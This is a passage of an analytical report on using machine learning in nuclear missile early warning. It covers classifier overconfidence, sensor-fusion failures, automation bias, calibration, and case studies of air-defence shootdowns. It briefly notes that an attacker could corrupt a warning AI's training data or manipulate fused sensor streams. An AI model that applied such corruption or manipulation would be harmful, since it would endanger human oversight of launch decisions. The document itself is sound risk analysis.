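A typical glint scores 2% and a typical missile 98%. Suppose an unknown kind of reflection gives x = 10, a value unlike any training example. The program gives it a 99.999% chance of being a missile, which is higher than the score for a typical missile. The score depends only on how far x lies on the missile side of the boundary, and the program cannot classify an event as neither a glint nor a missile. Neural networks use many more measurements, but they can fail in the same way. The confidence scores that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants attached to alerts would be misleading in such a case, even if they had proved accurate on ordinary launches.

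False confidence was a problem before machine learning, as the radar report of October 1979 shows. Engineers can add a separate check that flags unusual inputs, but the Fraunhofer tests on navigation interference showed that these checks are imperfect.

Testing can't establish how often a program will make this kind of mistake. If false alarms occur at random, a program that has run for three years without one could still have a true rate as high as one a year, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in ten years would take about 30 years without a false alarm. Even then, the result would hold only if future conditions resembled those of the trial. Simulation can shorten the testing, but it covers only the unusual events that someone thought to include. NORAD's software fix of June 1980 failed within days, even though its engineers had already seen the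 error it was meant to catch.

### Would better warning make war less likely?

The first argument for using AI in warning is the volume of data. Messmer argues that a model can find patterns faster and analyse the data more fully than a person, which could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* makes a similar case and suggests that better detection could strengthen deterrence. A high false-alarm rate could also lead people to ignore a real alarm, which Brown told Carter in 1980 he was determined to prevent.

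Both sources also give reasons for doubt. Messmer points out that there is little data from nuclear crises, so a program trained on other material may misread one. She adds that officers may not have the time or information to challenge a neural network's output, because its reasoning is hard to follow. The Federation of American Scientists warns that an attacker could corrupt the training data or distort the warning analysis. It calls for a standard assessment to test each system with realistic data and deliberate attacks. Such tests would be worthwhile, but they can't include every unusual event a warning system might meet.

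In the worked example, a warning from the better system during a crisis is as likely to be true as false, so a president has much more reason to believe it than a warning from the original system. That helps if the warning is real. But if machine learning has removed the familiar errors, most of the remaining false warnings will be unfamiliar ones, and the program may report high confidence in them. The people receiving them would have learned to trust the program, and their readiness to doubt it is a separate problem from its accuracy.

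Models of inadvertent nuclear war, meaning war that begins because a government mistakes a false alarm for an attack, make this trade-off explicit. In its simplest form, counting only alarms during a crisis, such a model multiplies four quantities:

yearly risk = f × c × s × l

Here f is the number of serious false alarms a year, c the share of time spent in crisis, s the chance that a false alarm survives the checks and reaches the president, and l the chance that the president then launches. The conference counts suggest that f is about 2.7. If crises take up 2% of the time, one alarm in 100 survives the checks and the president launches in one case in ten, the yearly risk is about 1 in 18,500. If instead one alarm in ten survives and the president launches half the time, the yearly risk is about 1 in 370, or roughly 13% over 50 years.

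The record doesn't rule out either set of assumptions. None of the four threat assessment conferences led to a missile attack conference, but with only four cases, the true chance of one doing so could be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. None of the four took place during a crisis as severe as the one over Cuba in 1962. Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler had the same problem with the much fuller model of the American and Russian systems they published in 2013. They could use public information for false alarms and past crises, but they had to rely far more on judgment for the chance that leaders would launch, and their estimates of the yearly risk varied by more than a factor of a hundred.

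The simple model also treats each alarm as an isolated event. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. At 600 launches a year, spread evenly, the chance of at least one real launch is 3.6% during a 32-minute alarm and 0.7% during a six-minute one. Most launches would come from a known site and follow a harmless path, but one could still briefly seem to confirm the false alarm. Software that exposes an error sooner would reduce this risk.

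Machine learning could therefore lower some terms in the model and raise others. A better classifier might halve the number of serious false alarms, as it might have done in 1979 and 1980, but the risk of war would still rise if each remaining alarm became more than twice as likely to pass the checks and convince the president.

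## Does merging sensor data weaken independent confirmation?

The checks for false alarms rely heavily on comparing infrared with radar, because the two rarely produce the same error. Fusion software combines their readings to give a better picture of the missile. But an officer who sees only the combined result may not be able to tell whether both sensors detected anything.

### What a second sensor adds

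The earlier worked example had a system that detected 99% of attacks and gave one false warning a year, at a time when the yearly chance of attack was 1 in 1,000. Only about one warning in a thousand was real. Suppose that a second sensor confirms 99% of real attacks and, by chance, 1 in 1,000 false warnings. In an average year the two sensors together produce

real confirmed warnings = 0.001 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.00098

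false confirmed warnings = 1 × 0.001 = 0.001

A confirmed warning is therefore real about half the time. The first sensor alone would have to cut its false warnings from one a year to one in a thousand years to do as well. Requiring the second sensor to confirm a warning excludes only one in a hundred of the attacks that the first detects.

Multiplying the probabilities in this way is correct only if the two sensors' errors are independent. Suppose instead that 5% of false warnings come from something that deceives both sensors. The number of false confirmed warnings rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051 a year, and a confirmed warning is real only about 2% of the time. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and even a small share of it does a lot of damage:

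| Share of false warnings that deceive both sensors | One false confirmed warning every | Share of confirmed warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 years | 50% |
| 0.1% | 500 years | 33% |
| 1% | 91 years | 8% |
| 5% | 20 years | 2% |

In the last row, making the second sensor ten times less likely to confirm a false warning by chance would hardly change the result, because nearly all the false confirmations have a shared cause. The second sensor is still worth having, since a 2% chance that a confirmed warning is real is about twenty times the chance with one sensor alone. In a crisis, when a president has most reason to believe a warning, the yearly chance of attack might be 1 in 10. A confirmed warning would then be real 99% of the time if the errors were independent and 66% of the time with the 5% shared cause.

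The 5% is only an illustration, and no government has published the real figure for its warning system. It would also be hard to measure, because at one false warning a year, engineers would wait 20 years on average to see a single case.

### What could deceive both sensors?

The oldest cause that can set off both kinds of sensor at once is a real but harmless rocket, such as the Norwegian one of 1995. Both would report it correctly, so their agreement wouldn't show whether it was an attack.

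Other common causes come from how engineers build and connect the software. Two learned classifiers, one for infrared and one for radar, may have trained on launches from the same simulator. If the simulator lacks a certain kind of space rocket, both may label that rocket as a missile. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that AI models could spread from one part of NC3 to another and be used for purposes nobody had intended. A model that spread would have the same flaws in each part.

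Shared software can introduce the same error into both sensors' data even when it doesn't use machine learning. If both sensors' data pass through one program that converts readings into map coordinates, a faulty update could shift both tracks by the same 200 kilometres. The two tracks would still agree, so a check that only compares them would miss the error. A GPS fault that put both sensors' clocks wrong by the same amount would have the same effect.

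A single cyber intrusion could also affect both sensors' reports if it entered a ground station that handles them. Hays warns that adversaries might manipulate data streams that allies share. Unlike the other causes, an attack can be timed, and the attacker would probably choose a crisis. The 5% share in the example would then be a poor guide because it assumes that failures occur at random.

### Where the software merges the data

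Fusion can take place at three stages of processing, and the earlier it happens, the less remains for a second sensor to confirm.

At the earliest stage, software combines the sensors' raw data before deciding whether there is anything to detect. Suppose that two infrared satellites each receive a signal of 3 standard deviations from a faint missile. With a detection threshold of 4.75 standard deviations, each satellite alone detects the missile in about 4% of frames. Adding the two images together, like adding two successive frames from one satellite, raises the signal to 4.2 standard deviations and the chance of detection to about 31%. Heat readings and radar echoes are too different to add directly, but a neural network can take both as inputs and learn which combinations indicate a missile.

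The strongest technical argument for fusion is that it finds targets that each sensor would miss on its own. But those targets have no separate detections to compare, so an officer who checks the radar's own report may find nothing.

At the second stage, each sensor forms its own track and the software merges the tracks. The usual method gives each position estimate a weight that depends on its error, σ:

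x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If the satellite's estimate has an error of 10 kilometres and the radar's has an error of 1 kilometre, the radar gets 99% of the weight. The merged track is almost entirely the radar's, although a display may credit it to both sensors. Before merging the two tracks, the software has to decide whether they belong to the same object, and it might accept any pair less than 30 kilometres apart. A glint off cloud 25 kilometres from the radar's track would then pass as confirmation, but would hardly move the merged track.

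Merging tracks also gives earlier results. Suppose a radar's error is 40 kilometres after one echo and shrinks with the square root of the number of echoes, so that it needs 16 echoes to reach 10 kilometres. If the software starts from a satellite estimate with an error of 20 kilometres, 12 echoes are enough. But the radar's track then partly depends on the satellite's. If the satellite was wrong, the radar starts from the wrong place, so its agreement with the satellite is weaker confirmation than if it had searched by itself.

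At the last stage, each sensor's software reaches its own verdict and a further rule combines them. Dual phenomenology is the strictest such rule, since it requires both verdicts to be positive. A weighted average is looser and can hide a disagreement. If the satellite program gives a 99% probability of a missile and the radar program gives 30%, weights of 70% and 30% produce a combined score of about 78%, the same as if both programs had given 78%. The officer would have good reason to treat these cases differently but could not tell them apart from the combined score. The Bavarian digital research institute bidt notes that the data behind an alarm are usually vague, uncertain and incomplete, and a single score conceals much of that.

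### What would strict separation cost?

Keeping the sensors apart has drawbacks too. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sensors Across the Spectrum*, Edward Waltz, an engineer at the electronics company Bendix, described how fighter pilots in the 1960s and 1970s had to combine two displays in their heads. One was for radar and the other, in a different format, was for the receiver that detected enemy radars. A warning officer with a dozen separate displays and a few minutes to read them might combine them badly.

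A strict two-sensor rule also fails when one sensor is missing. If an attacker destroys or jams the radar, or the missile arrives from a direction that no radar covers, the satellite's warning stays unconfirmed however clear it is. A government that followed such a rule would give its enemy a good reason to attack the radars first. Fusion software can keep working with the remaining sensors. It can also catch a target that is hard for one sensor to detect. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Operational Risk Management in Integrated Air Defense Systems and Operational Cyber* explains that an aircraft may evade one radar completely and still be found by a second on another frequency band.

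Merging raw data helps most in missile defence and air defence, where targets may be faint. A large salvo of intercontinental missiles is conspicuous enough for infrared sensors and radars each to detect it alone. Nuclear warning therefore gains less from merging raw data, and losing independent confirmation would do it more harm.

### What a Strategic Command instruction reveals

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 111-page US instruction on missile warning from 2011, which later rules may have replaced. Hayes's organisation, the Nautilus Institute, obtained a redacted copy through a freedom-of-information request. The instruction uses the term "dual phenomenology", so Peter Hays's statement that no unclassified government document contains it needs qualifying. (Hays, who wrote *On the Precipice*, is not the Peter Hayes who wrote the analysis.)

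The instruction defines warning coverage as the ability to detect long-range missiles by both infrared and radar. It rates each type of sensor green if it covers at least 75% of the threat area, yellow if it covers at least 25%, and red if it covers less. A sensor type can therefore be rated green while leaving up to a quarter of the area uncovered. These definitions measure whether confirmation is available, but don't forbid officers to act without it.

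The instruction also covers duplicate reports. Sensor sites send each message by a fast route and again by a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and the receiving computer has to delete the duplicate. Another error the instruction lists is releasing one missile event under two track numbers. If fusion software treated a copy as a second sensor's report, it would put the chance of an attack in the worked example at about a half, when it should still be one in a thousand.

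Hayes is more concerned about the links between regional and nuclear warning. The same satellites and ground control station serve both. For short-range missiles, American commaders accept more false reports in return for speed, a policy called "assured" warning in the instruction. Nuclear warning has to be unambiguous. If reports that met only the looser standard entered the nuclear warning stream and raised the number of false warnings in the example from one a year to ten, a confirmed warning would be real only 9% of the time, even with fully independent sensors.

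Hayes argues that loosely connected regional commands in the 1980s would have absorbed an error made by one of them, but that today's centralised system might amplify it within minutes. He infers this from the system's design rather than from a recorded incident. His argument is consistent with the false attack warning of November 1979, which officers exposed using sensor data that had bypassed NORAD's computers.

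### What do Chinese papers show?

China has the infrared satellites and large radars needed for two-sensor confirmation, but it is less clear whether its rules require it. In an April 2026 analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, Richter and Tom conclude that China probably has no such rule (*Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*). They argue from Chinese technical papers and military writing that China looks to better technology to reduce false alarms, since a confirmation rule could slow its response. They don't think China has automated retaliation.

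Some of their evidence is about speed. A 2020 Chinese military textbook, *The Science of Military Strategy*, stresses fast reaction and high alert for land-based missiles and hardly mentions false alarms. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that their authors worried mainly about missed detections, unlike American military analysts. More recently, a Chinese defence university praised an official at a Rocket Force research academy for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

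Staff linked to the army's Korla missile test complex in Xinjiang have worked on fusing data from several sensors to recognise ballistic missiles faster and with more automation. In two papers from 2017 and 2018, researchers affiliated with the armed forces feed a missile's characteristics from several sensors into an AI model that gives one combined output. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied why infrared satellites give false alarms and how to suppress them. Some Chinese analysts also expect AI to help tell real alarms from false ones and to give leaders more time.

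All this shows what Chinese researchers are interested in, but it is weak evidence about the rule commanders follow. Engineers everywhere publish papers on fusion because it is an interesting technical problem, while the conditions for launching nuclear weapons are rarely published. The United States also fuses its early-warning data. If a country with a strict two-sensor rule would produce nearly the same papers as a country without one, the papers are little help in telling them apart. The evidence on speed is more relevant, but the 904 writings are at least eight years old and cover AI in general, and the security measures the official removed may have had nothing to do with warning.

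Richter and Tom acknowledge much of this. They write that it is "difficult to assess with high confidence" whether China has such a requirement, and that fusing data doesn't rule one out. In their summary, they say that China "likely lacks" the safeguard, but in their conclusion they say only that it doesn't seem to be pursuing a robust one as a strategic priority. The evidence better supports the more cautious wording in the conclusion.

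Some Chinese statements, however, show that the danger of false alarms is familiar in Beijing. In 2021 an expert writing in the armed forces' newspaper, *PLA Daily*, cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a reason not to automate nuclear retaliation. In 2024 Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, argued that false alarms become more likely when the major powers raise the readiness of their nuclear forces. President Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that year that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these statements mentions confirmation by two sensors. A person who receives only one merged verdict still controls the decision but has no independent evidence to check the verdict against.

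Chinese opinion also seems more divided than the fusion papers suggest. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reports that China's move toward launch on warning gives it more reason to use AI on warning data, but that Chinese experts are debating the vulnerabilities this would create. Specialists at the Federation of American Scientists workshop sorted Chinese views of AI into four camps, from worried to optimistic, and thought that Xi might not share the armed forces' enthusiasm. According to the Arms Control Association, an official white paper of November 2025 says that China is improving its strategic early warning. This confirms the investment but doesn't settle how officers must check an alarm.

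### Keeping the evidence separate

Richter and Tom name signs that would make them think China has a two-sensor safeguard, and two of these would also serve as remedies elsewhere. One is what they call "dual algorithms", in which two separate programs assess the missile, one using only infrared data from satellites and the other using only radar data.

Separate programs can still make the same mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written independently to one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Across a million test cases, the programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. The students had probably found the same parts of the problem difficult. To be independent, learned programs would therefore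 need different training data and preferably different simulators, as well as separate computers and update schedules. Two copies of one network, each retrained on data from a different sensor, could be called "dual algorithms" but would not provide independent confirmation.

Another safeguard is visible provenance, a record of which sensors contributed to a result and what each one reported. DIU already wants alerts to state the origin of their data, but a list of sources is not enough, because "satellite and radar" could describe a track that is 99% radar. A better display would also show what the verdict would be without each sensor. In the averaging example, the combined 78% becomes 30% without the satellite and 99% without the radar, so the officer can see at once that the two disagree. Engineers can add this fairly easily to a system that merges verdicts. It is harder in a system that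 merges raw data, because the software has to process everything again for each sensor it leaves out, and a network trained on both inputs may behave unpredictably when one is missing.

Richter and Tom's second sign is that a fused result serves only as advice. It could direct a radar's search or alert missile defences while formal confirmation still came from the separate programs. This would keep most of the benefit of fusion for faint targets and early tracks. It is also consistent with Hays's advice that fusion software should preserve corroboration from independent sensors, and with his warning that automation built for speed may bypass those sensors.

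The arrangement works only if the separate results arrive in time to be useful. Richter and Tom expect that operators under pressure from an incoming strike may rely on a high-confidence fused score instead of waiting for two sensors to agree. If the fused score appears a minute before the radar's separate result, officers may wake the president before they learn that the radar detected nothing.

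## Do operators catch the machine's mistakes?

An officer who sees a fused score a minute before the radar's own result has to decide how far to trust the score. No public study shows how nuclear warning crews make that decision, but air-defence crews have faced similar ones for decades. Official investigators have reconstructed several cases in which air-defence crews shot down an airliner or a friendly aircraft. As far as outsiders know, the systems those crews used followed programmed rules, but a crew using a machine-learning system would face the same difficulty.

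### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the plane from the start. Seven minutes later Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, and two missiles killed all 290 people on the plane.

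The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. The data showed an aircraft climbing and sending a type of identification code that airliners use, but the crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving at them.

The F-14 label came from a single reply to an identity check, which carried a code that Iranian F-14s used. The label stayed even though the code never appeared again. The operator's equipment accepted replies only from a set distance, which he had to adjust by hand to follow a moving aircraft. He had first set it to the distance of the airfield, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there.

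The altitude error is harder to explain. In the last half minute before the decision, a crewman began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his read-out would have shown it climbing. The air-defence officer passed the report on to Rogers without checking his own read-out. The large screens Rogers was watching couldn't show live altitude. Medical specialists who studied the crew suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure what is happening misperceive data that don't fit.

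Rogers knew of a possible threat for about four minutes, but General George Crist of Central Command estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide. Crist thought the report of a dive might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was, because the aircraft was also approaching the ship and not answering warnings. Crowe had himself repeated the crewman's mistake by telling the public that the aircraft was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

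### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot crews made nearly the opposite mistake by believing a computer that was wrong. On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

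The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) traces the error to several causes. Engineers had written the classification rule to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, so it was broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The aircraft's transponder didn't answer the battery's electronic challenge, probably because its power supply had failed without alerting the airmen. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of challenge. If the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

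The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. It found that the crew had followed the procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but found the rules too weak to protect friendly aircraft.

On 2 April two Patriot missiles destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined both incidents and found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

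The board considered this design sensible for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot mistakenly shot down two aircraft, which is about one per 20,000 sorties but two of its 11 engagements, or 18%. When friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, even a very low error rate per aircraft can mean that a large share of the targets are friendly, just as most launch warnings are false when attacks are rare.

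### Flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, Iranian air defences were on alert for American retaliation after Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq. An Iranian crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 about three minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people aboard. The crew mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, according to The EurAsian Times' *Iran blames ‘wrong setting’ of missile defence system for shooting-down Ukrainian jet*.

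The crew had moved their Tor-M1 missile unit that morning and failed to realign it with north. Janes (2020) reports that the display therefore showed the airliner on a false bearing, so it didn't seem to be coming from the airport. The radar had detected a real object and the crew read the display correctly, but their alignment mistake had made the bearing wrong.

Iran required the operator to contact a command centre to verify a target and get approval to fire, according to *Operator Action #1*, part of a Canadian forensic report. The crew tried to report the object within 30 seconds of detecting it. Command never answered, according to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020). The operator fired without approval. Most of this account comes from Iran's government, whose forces fired the missiles, and the Canadian team complained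 that Iran had not disclosed enough about its chain of command.

FlightGlobal points out that four other flights had left the same airport after the unit moved, and that the inquiry didn't make clear why the crew singled out flight 752. If the unit tracked any of those flights, it would have shown them in the wrong place too. Comparing the displayed position of one of them with the known position of the airport could have exposed the error before flight 752 took off.

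In each case, the crew needed evidence from outside the failed step to catch the error. The Vincennes crew had that evidence on a console, but nobody looked at it. The other two crews had little access to such evidence. The first Patriot battery could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, because its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Iranian crew called but got no answer.

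### What experiments measure

Investigators study crews that failed, so their reports can't show how often crews succeed. Experiments can compare people who receive different advice on the same task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. They tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

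Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wing and the shapes of its wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft. They had ten seconds for each, or seven in the harder rounds. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

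People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence that wears off with further learning. The estimate for the most knowledgeable and experienced people is less certain, because only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

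Someone who can barely do the task has good reason to change an answer when an adviser described as well tested disagrees. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 right answers out of five, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to a military crew. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. To measure error, they used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice:

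| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8% | 18% |

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between them. Relying more on the better-tested adviser is good judgment, but the study can't show that West Point's training caused it. The cadets were volunteers, recognised the aircraft better and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. Practice scores did not statistically explain the difference between the groups, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

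Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make excessive doubt far more common than excessive trust. This figure is probably too high, because the trials they counted seem to include some in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer and the cadet kept it. They say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and AI advice was given in 44% of these rounds, which makes about 519 trials with advice, almost exactly the 516 they counted.

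They also cite the Vincennes as a case of operators doubting a machine too much, saying that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected the identification. But Crowe wrote in the official investigation that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify types of aircraft. The crew did disregard correct data, but no machine had identified the aircraft as an airliner.

Such experiments can show what makes people trust advice more or less, but they can't give an error rate for a warning crew. The participants worked alone for a few minutes, risked nothing and couldn't phone a radar site. The advice was also wrong far more often than a real system's would be. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more errors of this kind when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A warning crew whose software is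 wrong once a year may therefore trust it more than the participants trusted their advice, although officers also have training and colleagues.

### Too much trust and too little

The West Point task tested only whether people follow wrong advice. The other form of automation bias is failing to act because the machine has raised no alarm. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitoring instruments with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments showed it was wrong. A missile warning crew would face the same risk of missing an event if a program discarded a real launch as clutter.

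Frequent false alarms have the opposite effect, known as alarm fatigue. In experiments published in 1995, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. If a quarter of alarms are true and people respond to a quarter of them at random, they miss three out of four real events. Airline pilots make a similar choice when they switch off terrain warnings because of false GPS positions.

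Warning centres counter this with procedure. NORAD's officers held nearly seven routine conferences a day in 1979 and early 1980, whether or not they expected to find anything. A compulsory conference requires officers to respond to every unusual reading, but it can't ensure that they examine each one with the same care.

Better software can reduce alarm fatigue, but it also gives officers less practice at recognising false alarms, and unused skills fade. In a briefing after the 2003 war, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of their skills for keeping track of aircraft had "atrophied". The Army blamed the choice of training rather than automation, but when software does a task routinely, commanders have less reason to make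 people practise it. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that officers can drift from deciding to supervising as AI chooses which data and options they see. They offer no measurements, but their account fits the Patriot crews, who saw a missile symbol where a less processed display might have shown an object of uncertain type.

### When 90% means 60%

Engineers call a program well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. If alerts marked 90% are right only 60% of the time, an officer who trusts the scores will expect 10 false alerts in every 100 but get 40.

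The effect on decisions depends on what each mistake costs. If H is the harm from acting on a false alert and M the harm from ignoring a real one, acting does less harm on average when

p > H / (H + M)

where p is the probability that the alert is real. If H is three times M, the officer should act only above 75%. A score of 90% passes that test, but the true figure of 60% fails it. For 100 alerts, with M = 1 and H = 3:

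| | If the score were accurate | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 10 | 40 |
| Harm from acting on all 100 | 30 | 120 |
| Harm from ignoring all 100 | 90 | 60 |

An officer who believes the score acts on every alert and does twice as much harm as one who ignores them all.

The wrong score also distorts the conclusion an officer draws from other evidence. Suppose a radar detects 90% of real missiles and wrongly confirms 5% of false alerts. The chance that it detects nothing is 10% if the missile is real and 95% if it isn't, so this result divides the odds of a real missile by 9.5. Even an officer who reasons perfectly would still put the probability at 49% if they started from the wrong score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If they started from the true 60%, or 1.5 to 1, they would put it at 14%.

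This gap can arise without any fault in the sensor or the program. Suppose that half the examples used to set the scores were missiles, but in service only one object in seven is. When missiles and other objects are equally common, a score of 90% means the odds are 9 to 1 that the object is a missile. In service, the odds start at 1 to 6, so the same evidence raises them to only 1.5 to 1, or 60%. A program calibrated for a heavy missile attack would therefore give scores that were too high when most objects were friendly aircraft. Patriot's rules had a similar problem in Iraq.

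Engineers can correct the scores if they know whether enough of the past alerts were right. Three correct alerts out of the first five marked 90% would be weak evidence of a problem, because a well-calibrated program would do that badly about 8% of the time. Twelve out of 20 would be much stronger evidence, because a well-calibrated program would do that badly less than once in 2,000 times. But at the rate of serious American alarms in 1979 and 1980, about 2.7 a year, collecting 20 would take more than seven years. Space launches and tests provide results much faster, though a correction based on them may not hold in a crisis, when attacks are more likely.

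### Do the remedies work?

Training is the most common proposal, but its content matters more than its amount. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were fully trained, but the UK Ministry of Defence found that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introduction to AI could increase misplaced trust by giving people confidence before they learn its limits.

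Showing trainees the machine's failures has better support. In a 2008 experiment with 24 participants, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey exposed some of them to rare failures of an automated aid during training. Those participants checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The sample was small and the task was controlling an industrial process, but the method addresses the weakness the Tornado inquiry found.

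Explanations have a weaker record. In experiments published in 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Citing other research, Kahn and colleagues report that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The Defense Innovation Unit's requirement that every missile alert include its reasoning could therefore make a wrong alert more persuasive. An explanation is more useful if it points to something the officer can check, such as a radar track that should exist if the alert is real.

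Displaying the raw data helps only if the data are correct and someone looks at them. The Vincennes crew had the correct altitude on their consoles. Crowe recommended showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which would have shown the captain the decisive fact. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon promised to modify the displays and to give Aegis operators psychological tests. Modifying the displays addresses a known fault, but the tests are based on the assumption that calmer people would have read the existing displays correctly. Neither change would have helped the crew near Tehran, whose raw data were wrong.

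Another approach makes people think before they accept an answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that measures such as having people decide for themselves before seeing the AI's advice reduced misplaced reliance more than explanations did. Participants liked these designs least, so crews may find ways around them. Such measures also take time. A short delay would probably have prevented the Tornado shootdown, but it might have let a real anti-radiation missile kill the battery's crew.

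The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more oversight and control, which is a reasonable response to software that classifies aircraft too broadly. But more human control prevents accidents only when people are better than the machine at the part of the task they take over. The Vincennes crew had full control and still misread accurate data.

### When is a human approval a real check?

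Human approval improves a system only if the person rejects false alerts more often than real ones. Suppose 60 of 100 alerts are real. An officer who approves 95% of alerts, whether they are real or not, lets through 57 real and 38 false ones, so still only 60% of the approved alerts are real. An officer with separate radar data might also approve 95% of the real alerts but reject 80% of the false ones. That would let through 57 real and 8 false alerts, so 88% of the approved alerts would be real.

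Both officers satisfy a rule that a person must approve each action. The second can catch more of the program's mistakes because she has evidence that the program didn't produce and enough time to use it. She also needs the authority to refuse and a rule for what happens when nobody answers. The Iranian crew needed approval to fire, but they fired without it when the call failed.

An approver must also know which information came from a machine. Shanahan (2025), a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that nuclear decision-makers may not realise that AI in intelligence or conventional systems has shaped what they see. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. An officer would then know which assessments to check against separate evidence, though not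 whether they are right. Stanislav Petrov doubted the missile warning on his screen in 1983 partly because he knew that the system was new.

Commanders can measure how well crews catch false alerts by mixing some into exercises and counting how many each crew rejects. If a crew rejects 29 false alerts in a row, commanders can be 95% confident that it would accept fewer than one in ten under the same conditions. The exercises must also include realistic attacks, or a crew could score perfectly by rejecting everything. The tests should run on a separate simulator, because in November 1979 a simulated attack from a test appeared on NORAD's live screens.

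## How much time is there, and does AI add to it or take it away?

Tests of whether crews reject false alerts also need realistic time limits, because an officer who would find an error in ten minutes may have only five. The time available depends mostly on how far the missile has to travel. A missile on the path that needs the least energy covers 10,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from central Russia to the American Midwest, in about 32 minutes. One fired from a submarine 2,000 kilometres from its target arrives in about 12 minutes, and one fired from 1,000 kilometres away arrives in about 8. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and "only minutes" for submarine-launched, regional and hypersonic missiles.

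### Where the minutes go

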